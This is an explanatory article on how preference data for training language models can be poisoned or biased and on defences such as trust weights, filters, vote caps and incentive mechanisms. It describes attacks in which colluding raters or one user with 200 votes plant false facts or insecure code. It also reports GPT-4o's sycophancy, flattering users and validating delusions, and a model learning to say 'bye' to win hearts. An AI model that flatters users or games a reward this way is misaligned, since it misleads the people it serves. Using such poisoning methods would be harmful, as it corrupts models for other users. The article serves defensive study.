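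For large datasets, the formula may guarantee very little. With 42,537 honest records and *c* set to 1 for illustration, *D* must exceed about 109 before the formula requires the attacker to add even one record. The calculation also assumes simplified models and an attacker who knows everything about the training and can write answers with any features the attack needs.

In the experiments, DPO looked more fragile than RLHF. When both teams chose records at random, they needed to corrupt about the same number. Choosing influential records reduced the share needed against DPO from 4–5% to 0.5%, whereas choosing the most harmful conversations helped Rando and Tramèr little against RLHF's reward model. But the two teams measured success differently, and the DPO team trained for up to five passes over the data, while Rando and Tramèr mostly used one in the final stage of RLHF.

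RLHF has an advantage in its second stage, where the attacker can't pick the answers. That advantage is largest when the two stages use different data. Baumgärtner and his co-authors poisoned both the reward model's data and the example answers that their language model imitated. When they scored the resulting answers with a clean reward model, it rarely picked the planted answers until they made up most of the candidates. They recommend separate sources for the two stages, or a trusted source for the reward model. With DPO, the developer can make the attack harder by keeping the model closer to its starting point. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that this reduced the damage, but it also limits what the model learns from honest raters.

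### Training that assumes a known error rate

If a developer knows that a fraction ε of labels are wrong at random, it can correct for them. The simplest version works on the share of votes. If the observed share for answer A is *q*, the estimated honest share is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{q - \varepsilon}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

If 10% of labels are flipped at random and A's observed share is 58%, the corrected share is (58 − 10)/(100 − 20), or 60%, which is the true share. Robust DPO builds a correction for random flips into its training formula.

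Collusion breaks the assumption that errors are random. Suppose a bloc has pushed A's share down from 60% to 45%, and the developer still assumes random mistakes at a rate of 10%. The corrected share is 35/80, or about 44%. The correction slightly enlarges the false majority against A because it moves every majority, true or false, further from 50%.

Researchers have begun to test defences against deliberate label flips. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) compares defences under targeted attacks, which are a much harder test than random noise. But the researchers choose the flips before they train any of the defences, so the comparison can't show how the defences would perform against an attacker who knew which one to expect.

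### Trust weights for individual raters

Another approach is to learn how far to trust each rater. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater *k* a weight α in the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P_k(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answer A scores 1 point higher than answer B, a rater with a weight of 1 should choose A 73% of the time, a rater with a weight of 0 half the time, and a rater with a weight of −1 only 27% of the time. The training program learns the weights and the scores together. When a rater consistently picks the worse answer, their weight becomes negative and the program reverses their votes, which makes those votes as informative as an honest rater's.

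If you reverse the sign of every score and every weight in the formula, all the probabilities stay the same, so the data fit equally well with the honest and adversarial raters swapped. The method therefore assumes that reliable raters outnumber adversarial ones. When that was true in artificial data, it found the right direction in about 99% of settings. It also beat three other methods at training simulated robots, but the researchers didn't test it on language models.

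Fake accounts can break the majority assumption directly. Colluding raters can also do so on one subject while remaining a small minority overall.

Giving each rater a single weight causes a subtler problem. Suppose a rater judges 198 pairs honestly and lies about two that concern a certain company. The program gives the rater a high weight because of the 198 honest judgments, then applies that weight to the two lies. Hosseini and colleagues describe methods for language models, such as RE-PO and RGPO, that also estimate how reliable each rater is. Those estimates should also be high for a rater who is honest about almost every pair.

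Negative weights could also reverse the votes of honest raters. Raters can reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot should be brief, but not about whether a robot completed its task. If 60% of raters always preferred long answers and 40% always preferred short ones, the program could treat the second group as adversaries and count their votes as votes for long answers. To use this method for matters of taste, a developer would have to keep the weights from going below zero, which would remove the method's main advantage.

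All of these methods need to know who supplied each label, which public datasets often don't record.

### Filtering out suspicious records

Junlin Wu and colleagues tested several filters meant to remove false labels before the final training. One trains a reward model, deletes the records that fit it worst and trains again. The researchers even let it delete 1.5 times as many records as they had flipped, though a real developer wouldn't know how many were flipped. On the LLaMA safety data, with only 0.3% of labels flipped, the attack still succeeded almost every time.

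The invented answer with 100 comparisons shows why such a filter can fail. After the attack, the answer has 90 wins and 10 losses. A reward model trained on these records will learn that the answer is good, so the records that fit worst will be the 10 honest losses. The filter would delete them, removing the remaining evidence against the attacker. Such filters rely on false labels being unusual, but a coordinated group can make the honest labels unusual instead.

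Another filter looks for poisoned records that form a separate group in the model's internal representation of the data. This works for some image classifiers, but Pathmanathan and colleagues found no such separation in language models, even with 5% of the data poisoned. A defence called ALIBI, which adds randomness to training, did better in some of Junlin Wu's tests. With 10% of the Amazon-based preferences flipped, it cut the success rate for promoting a product from 100% to about 60%, but it made no difference on the LLaMA data.

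Junlin Wu and her co-authors suggest changing how developers collect labels. A developer could hire many raters, give each a small share of the work and take a majority vote on every pair. If four of 70 raters collude and each pair goes to one rater, the four control 5.7% of the labels. If each pair goes to three raters chosen at random, the chance that at least two are colluders, enough to decide the vote, is about 0.7%.

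Taking the majority vote of three raters on each pair triples the labeling cost, and it works best on pairs where honest raters agree. If honest raters split 60–40 on a pair, the two honest raters on a panel will disagree 48% of the time, and a single colluder then has the deciding vote.

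## Feedback buttons open to every user

Usually only one person sees each chatbot reply, so a developer can't take a majority vote on its thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating, as it can when three contractors compare the same pair of answers. Developers don't hire these users or assign them anything to rate. The users write the prompts themselves, and opening an account usually takes little more than an e-mail address or a phone number.

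### How a click becomes training data

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on such clicks. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could hold a finger on a reply and add a heart, but only about 0.1% of replies got one. Meta built a dataset of a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart. At that rate, it takes about 100 million replies to collect 100,000 hearts, so the few people who react have a lot of influence.

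The team then trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on a weighted combination of three scores. Helpfulness and safety, both based on expert raters' labels, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The heart score had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, and Meta tested the three resulting models on real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
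|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models became more cheerful, but they also learned to say goodbye. People often leave a heart at the end of a chat, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. The model with the highest weight sometimes said "bye" repeatedly while the user was still chatting. The 28% increase amounted to only 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, yet everyone in that test group got the new personality.

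A developer can also train the language model directly on single votes, much as DPO does with pairs. One popular method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), computes this penalty for each vote:

$$1 - \frac{1}{1 + e^{-f\beta(r - z)}}$$

Here *f* is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, *r* is the logarithm of the reply's current probability divided by its probability before training, *z* measures how far the model has drifted overall on that prompt, and β is a constant. The program lowers the penalty by making the reply more likely after a thumbs-up and less likely after a thumbs-down. Like the reward model's penalty for pairs, this penalty does not depend on who voted.

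Clicks can affect users without being used to train a language model. Companies run A/B tests, in which a random group of users gets a new version, and may use that group's clicks to decide whether to release it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chose which model would answer each question. OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals that included how often users preferred the responses.

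### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

OpenAI may train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opts out, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default. Users who opt out can still click thumbs up or thumbs down, and OpenAI treats the entire conversation as part of that feedback.

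When someone clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic also stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train models on it. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company separates the feedback from the user's ID before using it. This protects privacy but could make manipulation harder to detect. Unless Anthropic replaces the ID with a code or checks for repeat voters first, 200 votes from one person will look the same as one vote each from 200 people.

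Neither company's policy gives the weight of a click in training or a limit on how many votes from one person can count.

### One user with 200 votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Choshen and colleagues (2025) tested what a single dishonest user could do with only prompts and votes. The user prompts the chatbot so that it sometimes gives a false or harmful answer, then uses their votes to favour that answer.

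The main experiments trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with KTO. The standard setup used 2,000 votes, 200 from the attacker and the rest ordinary ratings from the UltraFeedback dataset. The researchers then asked the model about the subject without the attacker's special prompts, as any other user might. In one test the model chose between a true and a false answer (or safe and unsafe code), and in the other it answered freely.

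| What the attacker planted | Chose the planted answer, before | Chose it, after | Gave it when answering freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented jungle animal called a wag | 5% | 51–65% | No effect with up to 2,000 false votes |
| False financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 | 34% | 81% | No effect with up to 2,000 false votes |
| Code that skips a security check when contacting a cryptocurrency exchange | 0–3% | 53% | 60% |

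The last column matters most because people rarely give a chatbot two answers to choose from. The false facts hardly spread to ordinary questions. They appeared in 16% of free answers in a preliminary test where 5,000 of the 10,000 votes were false, but a single user is unlikely to supply half of a company's feedback.

The insecure code is more worrying. Hilel and colleagues suggest that it spread more easily because the model could already write both secure and insecure code, so the attack only had to make insecure code more likely, whereas a new fact has to override what the model learned before. If so, attackers would do better to reinforce a bad behavior the model is already capable of than to teach it something new. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge barely changed, so a developer who relied on such a test wouldn't notice the attack.

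Adding honest votes didn't help much. With 1,000 false votes about financial news, the model chose the false answer 85% of the time when there were 2,000 ordinary votes and 73% when there were 10,000. The researchers conclude that the number of false votes matters more than their share. That agrees with the experiments on fixed datasets, where a few concentrated labels did the most damage. But the test was easy for the attacker. The ordinary votes were about unrelated subjects, whereas real users who asked about the S&P 500 and got a false answer could vote it down. Zephyr had also already trained on the dataset the ordinary votes came from, so it had little left to learn from them.

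The vote counts are also less certain than the table suggests. An earlier version of the paper reports 2,000 false votes out of 5,000 for the insecure-code result, while the latest version reports 200 out of 2,000. With DPO instead of KTO, the planted fact appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of free-form answers. The researchers call this comparable to KTO, which seems to overstate the similarity.

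Nobody has publicly demonstrated the attack on a commercial chatbot. It works only if the company trains on raw votes and the attacker's votes are included in the training data. If the company used a random 1% of its votes, an attacker would have to cast 20,000 to get 200 included. The company might also notice that one account kept sending nearly identical prompts.

### The update that flattered people

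In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

The release finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

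In a fuller account published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked good separately, but OpenAI believes that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

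A simple sum shows how this can happen. Suppose training rewards each reply with

$$R = \text{primary score} + w \times \text{click score}$$

In an invented example, an honest reply gets a primary score of 1.0 and a click score of 0.3, while a flattering reply gets 0.8 and 0.7. The honest reply earns the higher total as long as *w*, the weight on the click score, is below 0.5. Raising *w* above 0.5 makes training favour the flattering reply, even though the scores stay the same.

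The users who clicked ChatGPT's feedback buttons honestly reported what they liked, and nobody was attacking the system. But the users had a personal stake in their ratings, because flattering replies are pleasant to read. This biased their ratings in the same direction without any coordination, so collecting more clicks would have made the measurement more precise without removing the bias.

It's less clear how much of the flattery came from the clicks. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and hasn't published a test that removes only the click reward. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that in March company leaders were getting strange e-mails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Those e-mails came before the April update, so it can't have caused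 them.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's standard tests of the new model generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI said its testers hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes the New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone found it too sycophantic and advised against releasing it. According to the same summary, the version had won its A/B tests because users came back more often.

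That kind of A/B test is a poor check on a reward based on clicks, since both measure whether users are pleased. The forum post *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that choosing updates this way gradually selects for models that keep people coming back, whether or not the models help them.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let bad behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In August, *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said OpenAI had "changed how we use feedback", but did not explain how. It also said that OpenAI still paid attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly.

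The next major model, GPT-5, was less sycophantic. Its system card, as quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, reports that the main model scored 0.052 on a sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit, also found GPT-5 less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the chat interface, but still counted nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn.

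### How far sincere approval leans

Users don't always prefer the most flattering chatbot. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned about 400 people to versions of GPT-5.4-mini with different instructions. Participants discussed politics with the chatbot or got feedback on e-mails they had written. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the version that put accuracy ahead of agreement was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic.

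People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, but they didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. This suggests users penalize disagreement more than they reward extra flattery, so clicks might discourage honest criticism more than they encourage extreme praise.

Ratings from real users show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation: those that could distort the user's beliefs, those in which the user handed moral judgments over to the chatbot, and those in which the user handed over personal decisions. The researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a different reply, so some of the gap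 may come from who has these conversations.

A bias in users' raw clicks doesn't necessarily carry over to the model. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On prompts designed to invite the kind of replies that users' clicks favoured, it neither favoured those replies much nor discouraged them.

### Which safeguard stops which problem

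A small coordinated group can have the same effect on the vote as a bias shared by many users who aren't coordinating. In the earlier example, a bloc with a sixth of the labels turned a 60–40 majority for answer A into a tie. Without the bloc, the vote would also be tied if every user were 10 percentage points less likely to choose A than they should be.

Limiting the votes counted per account works against the bloc. If a developer counted at most five votes per account on one subject, 200 votes would take 40 accounts, and the protection would depend on the price of fake accounts, as it does on Arena. Such a limit does nothing about flattery, because the votes for it come from many different users, most of whom rarely click.

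Capping the weight of clicks in the total reward counters the bias that users share. Meta found that a weight of 0.1 kept most of the helpfulness that a weight of 0.3 lost. A cap is less reliable against a planted falsehood, because it only helps if another part of the reward penalizes the falsehood. A helpfulness score may be lower for obvious flattery but unaffected by a false claim that wags exist.

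Waiting before training on votes gives a developer time to find suspicious accounts and delete their votes, but it doesn't correct sincere votes that were mistaken. For those, the developer would have to ask users again later, and even that would catch only some mistakes. In the Claude data, conversations got fewer thumbs-up than average when people had acted on the chatbot's advice or wording, often with regret, and more than average when people had apparently adopted a false belief. People who still hold the false belief have no reason to change their vote.

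Held-out checks, which use questions and judges kept separate from the clicks, can catch both flattery and planted answers if they test for each one specifically. The judges in a check for flattery should be people the model isn't flattering. To look for planted answers, a developer could take the subjects that attracted the most one-sided votes and compare the model's answers on them before and after training.

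## Rules for paying and counting raters

Vote caps and held-out checks limit the damage dishonest raters can do, but those raters still have a reason to lie. A developer could try to remove that reason by changing how it counts or pays for raters' choices. Researchers call a counting rule strategyproof if no single rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. This definition covers only raters acting alone, so a group may still be able to gain by misreporting together under a strategyproof rule.

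### Ranking a rival last

Standard reward models don't meet even that definition. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters disagree, these models rank answers by Borda count, which is each answer's average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data and raters who compare every pair of answers equally often.

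Suppose five raters compare answers A, B and C. Three prefer A to B and B to C. The other two prefer B to A and A to C. If everyone is honest, A beats B 60% of the time and beats C every time, for an average of 80%. B averages 70%, so the reward model ranks A first. The two raters who prefer B can make the model rank B first by claiming that C is better than A.

| | A's average | B's average | C's average |
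|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| Two raters pretend to prefer C to A | 60% | 70% | 20% |

B now comes first, although three of the five raters still prefer A to B. Nobody lied about A and B, so rechecking that comparison would find nothing wrong. If only one rater had lied, A and B would have tied at 70%. In practice, the liars would also have to receive the comparison between A and C and guess how everyone else would vote.

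Borda count also ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and his co-authors imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions and is trained on feedback from mostly well-off users. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to a poor student and −1 to a rich one, and 80% of users are rich. Mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, but 80% of users would vote against it. The paper proves that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

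A developer might therefore want to estimate how much each rater cares. That gives raters something new to lie about.

### One rater who exaggerates

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied raters who misreport their preferences. In their model, each of *k* raters judges *n* fixed pairs of answers and has private weights on features of an answer. A dishonest rater chooses as if their weights were different. The developer wants the behaviour that gives the raters the highest average benefit.

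One of their examples has two raters and two features, say detail and warmth. The first rater cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Answer A has 0.5 of each, while answer B has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. With honest raters, A scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and B scores 0.75, so the developer picks A.

The first rater can do better by pretending to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. A then appears to be worth 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 to this rater, so its total falls to 0.5. The developer picks B, and the first rater gets a benefit of 0.75 instead of 0.5.

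The damage can be far greater. Suppose one answer is nearly worthless to everybody but has a lot of some feature that no rater cares about. A rater who slightly prefers that answer can get the developer to pick it by claiming to care intensely about the feature. That rater gains very little, while the others lose almost all the value they would have gotten from a better answer.

This worst case arises only if the method counts strong preferences at full strength. In the paper's construction, the honest raters have mild preferences and the liar claims a very strong one, which outweighs all the others. One person has less influence on a reward model trained on pooled labels, because a rater who supplies 1% of the labels has about 1% of the votes. The result is a good reason to be careful with methods that estimate each rater's preferences separately and add them up.

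Making such a method fully strategyproof could greatly reduce its benefit to raters. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, any strategyproof rule that can choose among three or more options must let one fixed voter decide. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this theorem, and a later version that covers rules involving chance, to show that a strategyproof method may achieve only 1/*k* of the best possible benefit, where *k* is the number of raters. With 100 raters, for example, the deciding rater's favourite answer might be worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, while another answer is worth nearly 1 to all 100. The method would pick the first answer and achieve about 1% of the available benefit. The loss would be much smaller if the raters mostly agreed.

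### Using the median

The researchers avoid this limit by adding an assumption and using medians. Suppose five raters give an answer scores of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6, and the developer uses the mean, 5.2. A rater who believes the score should be 6 can raise the mean to 6 by reporting 10. The median stays at 5 whatever that rater reports.

Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, applies this idea to the weights:

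1. It estimates each rater's weights from that rater's labels, along with a range of plausible values.
2. For each feature, it takes the median weight across raters.
3. It chooses the behaviour that does best when the medians take their least favourable plausible values.

The added assumption is that the developer can adjust every feature independently, for example by making answers warmer without making them less detailed. If the weights are known exactly, only the sign of each median then matters, and a rater can't change that sign in their own favour by exaggerating. Real answers are less flexible, since a developer can't make them both more detailed and much shorter.

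With a limited number of labels, a rater may still gain a little by lying. The gain is at most proportional to

$$\kappa \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where *d* is the number of features, *n* is the number of labels per rater, and κ is lower when the rater's pairs cover the model's possible behaviours well. Quadrupling the labels halves this limit.

The method also has a price in quality. Leaving out constants and minor factors, the benefit it achieves can fall short of the best possible by

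$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. If a developer doubles the number of raters, each rater must supply four times as many labels to keep the second term constant, so the developer needs eight times as many labels in total.

The first term also assumes that the median gets close to the mean as the number of raters grows. That holds if opinions are spread symmetrically, but not in the Pell Grant example, where the mean is +1.2 and the median is −1. Using the median would mean leaving out the information even with a million honest students.

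The median helps less against collusion than it seems to. It stops a rater from gaining influence by exaggerating, but a bloc gains influence through the number of its members. Three of the five raters can make the median 10 by all reporting 10. A bloc can also succeed without a majority. If 60 honest raters want more of some feature and 40 want less, 20 colluders who ask for less bring the median to the dividing line between the two sides. A bloc of the same size, one sixth of the total, turned a 60–40 majority into a tie under ordinary counting.

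### Charging raters for their influence

Several 2024 papers that Kleine Buening and colleagues discuss use payments instead, often based on the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism from auction theory. VCG charges each participant for the loss their report causes everyone else.

Suppose the honest raters together value answer A at $10 more than B, and one dishonest rater values B at $1 more than A. If that rater claims to value B at $20 more, B wins, but the rater has to pay the $10 that the others lost. The lie therefore leaves the rater $9 worse off.

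Two colluders can avoid the charge. If each claims that B is worth $20 more, B would still win by $20 to $10 if one of their reports were removed. Neither report changed the outcome on its own, so neither colluder pays anything.

Payments also require a developer to bill its raters or pay each one a different amount, and Kleine Buening and his co-authors consider such schemes often impractical. Payment rules can also be designed automatically. An and Du describe auction rules built from neural networks and trained to keep "regret" low, where regret is the most that one bidder could gain by misreporting. The training program has to search for the most profitable misreport and may miss it, so a rule can look safe in training and still fail when a bidder finds that misreport. Low regret, like strategyproofness, limits only what a bidder can gain by misreporting alone. In February 2026 An and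 Du still counted incentive guarantees and strategic manipulation among the field's open problems.

### Gold questions

Most paid raters don't care which answer wins, and the developer's main problem is getting them to read both. Gold questions, whose right answers the vendor knows, give raters a reason to do so if each right answer earns a bonus. The rater has to take care over every item because any of them could be gold.

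Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, give a condition for when this works. If careful judging costs the rater *c* in effort, a right answer earns a bonus *B*, and careful and careless raters are right with probabilities *a* and *g*, the share of items that the vendor checks must be at least

$$p = \frac{c}{B(a - g)}$$

Suppose the effort is worth $1, the bonus is $20, a careful rater is right 80% of the time and a coin toss is right 50% of the time. Then *p* is 1/(20 × 0.3), or one item in six. With a $50 bonus, it would be one in 15. The vendor would pay careful raters about $2.67 per item in bonuses either way, so larger, rarer bonuses require fewer gold questions without costing more. They also make a rater's income less predictable.

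Bonuses give raters little incentive to work carefully on matters of taste. If the vendor uses a trusted person's opinion as the right answer and honest people split 60–40, a careful rater matches it 52% of the time, only two percentage points more often than a rater who guesses at random. Even if the vendor checked every item, the bonus would have to be $50 to repay $1 of effort.

Gold questions are also weak against bribes. If a rater's honest judgment is right 80% of the time, reversing it makes them right only 20% of the time. With a $20 bonus for each correct gold answer, they lose an average of $12 per gold question, or $2 per item if one item in six is a gold question. Anyone who offers more than $2 per false label can therefore outbid the vendor. The threat of dismissal raises the price of a bribe, but if the briber cares about a subject that no gold question covers, the rater loses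 nothing by lying about it.

### Paying raters for agreement

Peer prediction pays raters by comparing their reports, so the vendor doesn't need to know the right answers. The simplest version pays two raters whenever their answers match. If each is right 80% of the time and they make mistakes independently, they agree on 68% of items (0.8² + 0.2²), but they would agree on all of them if both always clicked on the first answer.

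Later versions subtract the agreement expected by chance, which the vendor estimates by comparing the raters' answers to different items. For raters *i* and *j*, the payment is

$$\text{match} - \sum_s F_i(s) F_j(s)$$

where "match" is 1 if they agree and 0 if not, and *F*(*s*) is how often each rater gives answer *s* on other items. Suppose the better answer appears first half the time, and so does the longer one, but length has nothing to do with quality.

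| What the two raters do | Agreement | Expected by chance | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Both always click "first" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both pick the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| One judges honestly, one picks the longer answer | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The subtraction removes the reward for always clicking "first". But raters who look only at length earn nearly three times as much as honest ones, without reading anything. Honesty pays best when everyone else is honest, but an honest rater earns nothing on average when everyone else goes by length.

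Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown proved that no rule of this general kind can guarantee that honesty is the most profitable outcome for raters if the rule works without advance knowledge of how honest ratings are distributed. Such a rule can't separate raters who agree because they read the answers from raters who agree because they used some easy shortcut. They had student essays in mind, where a grader can see the length and spot a few grammatical errors at a glance.

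People who rate AI outputs can also take a shortcut by asking a chatbot. Subtracting chance agreement from their pay still leaves a reward for using the same chatbot, because its answers vary from item to item and the raters who copy them match more often than chance predicts.

Raters who collude openly can agree on a rule unrelated to the content, such as picking whichever answer contains more commas. Tests for shared mistakes might catch them, but those tests flag as suspicious the same close agreement that peer prediction rewards.

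### The Halloween game

Raters might be honest anyway, out of habit or because they can't coordinate with strangers. Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this in *Trick or Treat* (2014) on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where 1,988 people played 861 games in the main experiment.

The players played the role of children on Halloween. In each round, they visited a house that gave out M&M's either 20% or 70% of the time and gummy bears otherwise, and each player secretly received one sweet. A clown then asked what they had received and paid them according to everyone's claims. Players couldn't talk to each other, but after each round they saw a summary of the others' claims. They received $1 for taking part and a bonus equal to their average payment over 20 or 30 rounds.

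| Payment rule | Result |
|---|---|
| $1.50 if two players both claim M&M's, $1.20 if both claim gummy bears, little for a mismatch | About 46% of games ended with everyone always claiming M&M's |
| $1.50 for any match, $0.10 for a mismatch | 36% ended with everyone always claiming gummy bears |
| Four players, with a rule under which one could always gain by breaking a unanimous claim | Under 5% ended in any fixed pattern of claims, and none in honesty |
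| Four players, $0.15 for unanimous claims and an expected $0.50 for honesty | Under 2% ended in unanimous claims, and none in honesty |
| A flat $0.90 per round, playing alone | Two thirds of players were honest in every round |

Under each of the first four rules, a player whose companions were all honest couldn't gain by lying, so it would have been stable for everyone to be honest. But at most about 5% of games under any of these rules ended with all players honest. Under the first rule, players had good reason to abandon honesty, since they earned $1.50 each if they all claimed M&M's and an expected $0.91 each if they were all honest. The last two peer-prediction rules made coordination difficult or unprofitable, but most players still didn't settle on telling the truth.

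The experiment is good evidence that strangers can find a profitable shared answer without talking, but weaker evidence that flat pay would produce honest AI ratings. The players already knew which sweet they had, so telling the truth took no effort, while a contractor has to read two answers to give an honest rating. The instructions also made it clear that false claims were acceptable, which vendors don't tell their raters. The researchers note that peer prediction may be better suited to tasks where honesty takes more effort than strategic behaviour.

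Other results are more favourable. In an earlier study by John and colleagues, more psychologists admitted to questionable research practices when the survey used a payment rule designed to reward honesty. They were reporting their own conduct, which they could do without reading anything.

### Spot checks with flat pay

A vendor could have a trusted person recheck some items and use peer prediction for the rest. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown compared this with a simpler scheme that has the same kind of spot check but pays a flat fee for unchecked items. The simpler scheme needs no more checks than the combined one, and often fewer.

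The figures from the earlier examples show why. Suppose a match is worth $20, careful judging costs $1 of effort, and the trusted person is always right. With flat pay, checking one item in six is enough, as before. Under the combined scheme, raters who all go by length earn an average of $10 for each unchecked item (0.5 × $20), while honest raters earn $3.60 (0.18 × $20). If both kinds of payment subtract chance agreement, honesty becomes the more profitable choice for the group only when

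$$6p + 3.6(1-p) - 1 \ge 10(1-p)$$

This means checking about 60% of the items. The spot checks have to outweigh the extra money that peer prediction pays raters who use the shortcut. With flat pay, each rater's best choice does not depend on what the others do.

The researchers proved that, under fairly natural conditions, the simpler scheme needs no more checks than any combined scheme based on the peer-prediction rules they knew of. They had also used it for three years to grade assignments in a large university class, and report that it worked well.

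Spot checks also resist some kinds of collusion. Raters can share the answers to a fixed set of gold questions, but not if the vendor checks ordinary items chosen at random after the raters have finished. Raters also can't raise each other's pay by agreeing. Spot checks don't stop raters from taking bribes, however, and when honest people disagree about an item, the trusted person's judgment is still only one opinion.

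### What filtering raters removes

A vendor may drop raters who seem unreliable instead of paying for quality. The most obvious test is to ask a rater nearly the same thing twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, applied this test to two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people rated chatbot answers or the harmfulness of prompts.

Some of the contradictions were extreme. One PRISM rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms rater scored the harm of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 out of 100, and a reworded version at zero. The typical PRISM rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on 56% of the similar pairs they rated, and the typical PluriHarms rater's on 37%. A strict filter would therefore remove a large share of ordinary raters.

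Inconsistent raters also have different opinions from the rest. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

The abstract describes the 13 points as the effect of filtering, but the results section gives them as the gap between the two halves. Dropping one half would move the overall average by about half that much. Some of the gap may also come from the scale, because a rater who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

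Nobody knows which set of verdicts is better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. They also found no demographic or psychological trait that reliably predicts inconsistency. Still, a developer that filters raters for quality could unintentionally make its model considerably stricter about harm.

Filtering raters for consistency can also help a colluding bloc. Suppose 20 of 120 raters follow an agreed rule and never contradict themselves. If the developer removes the less consistent half, all 60 removed raters may be honest, which would raise the bloc's share from one sixth to one third.

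Removing suspect labels one at a time may do less harm. In *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, Fujisawa et al. (2025) removed labels that their method had flagged as wrong in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and several training methods then produced better results. A developer would still have to check whose opinions those labels expressed. Like trust weights, a method that treats disagreement with the majority as error can count a minority's honest preferences against them.

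Developers can also preserve disagreement among raters. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, 2025) train a small set of weighted reward models to match the split in people's preferences. If 60% of raters prefer answer A, reward models with 60% of the total weight should prefer it too. Each reward model can then be used to train a separate version of the language model. Developers don't need to know who supplied each label to use this method.

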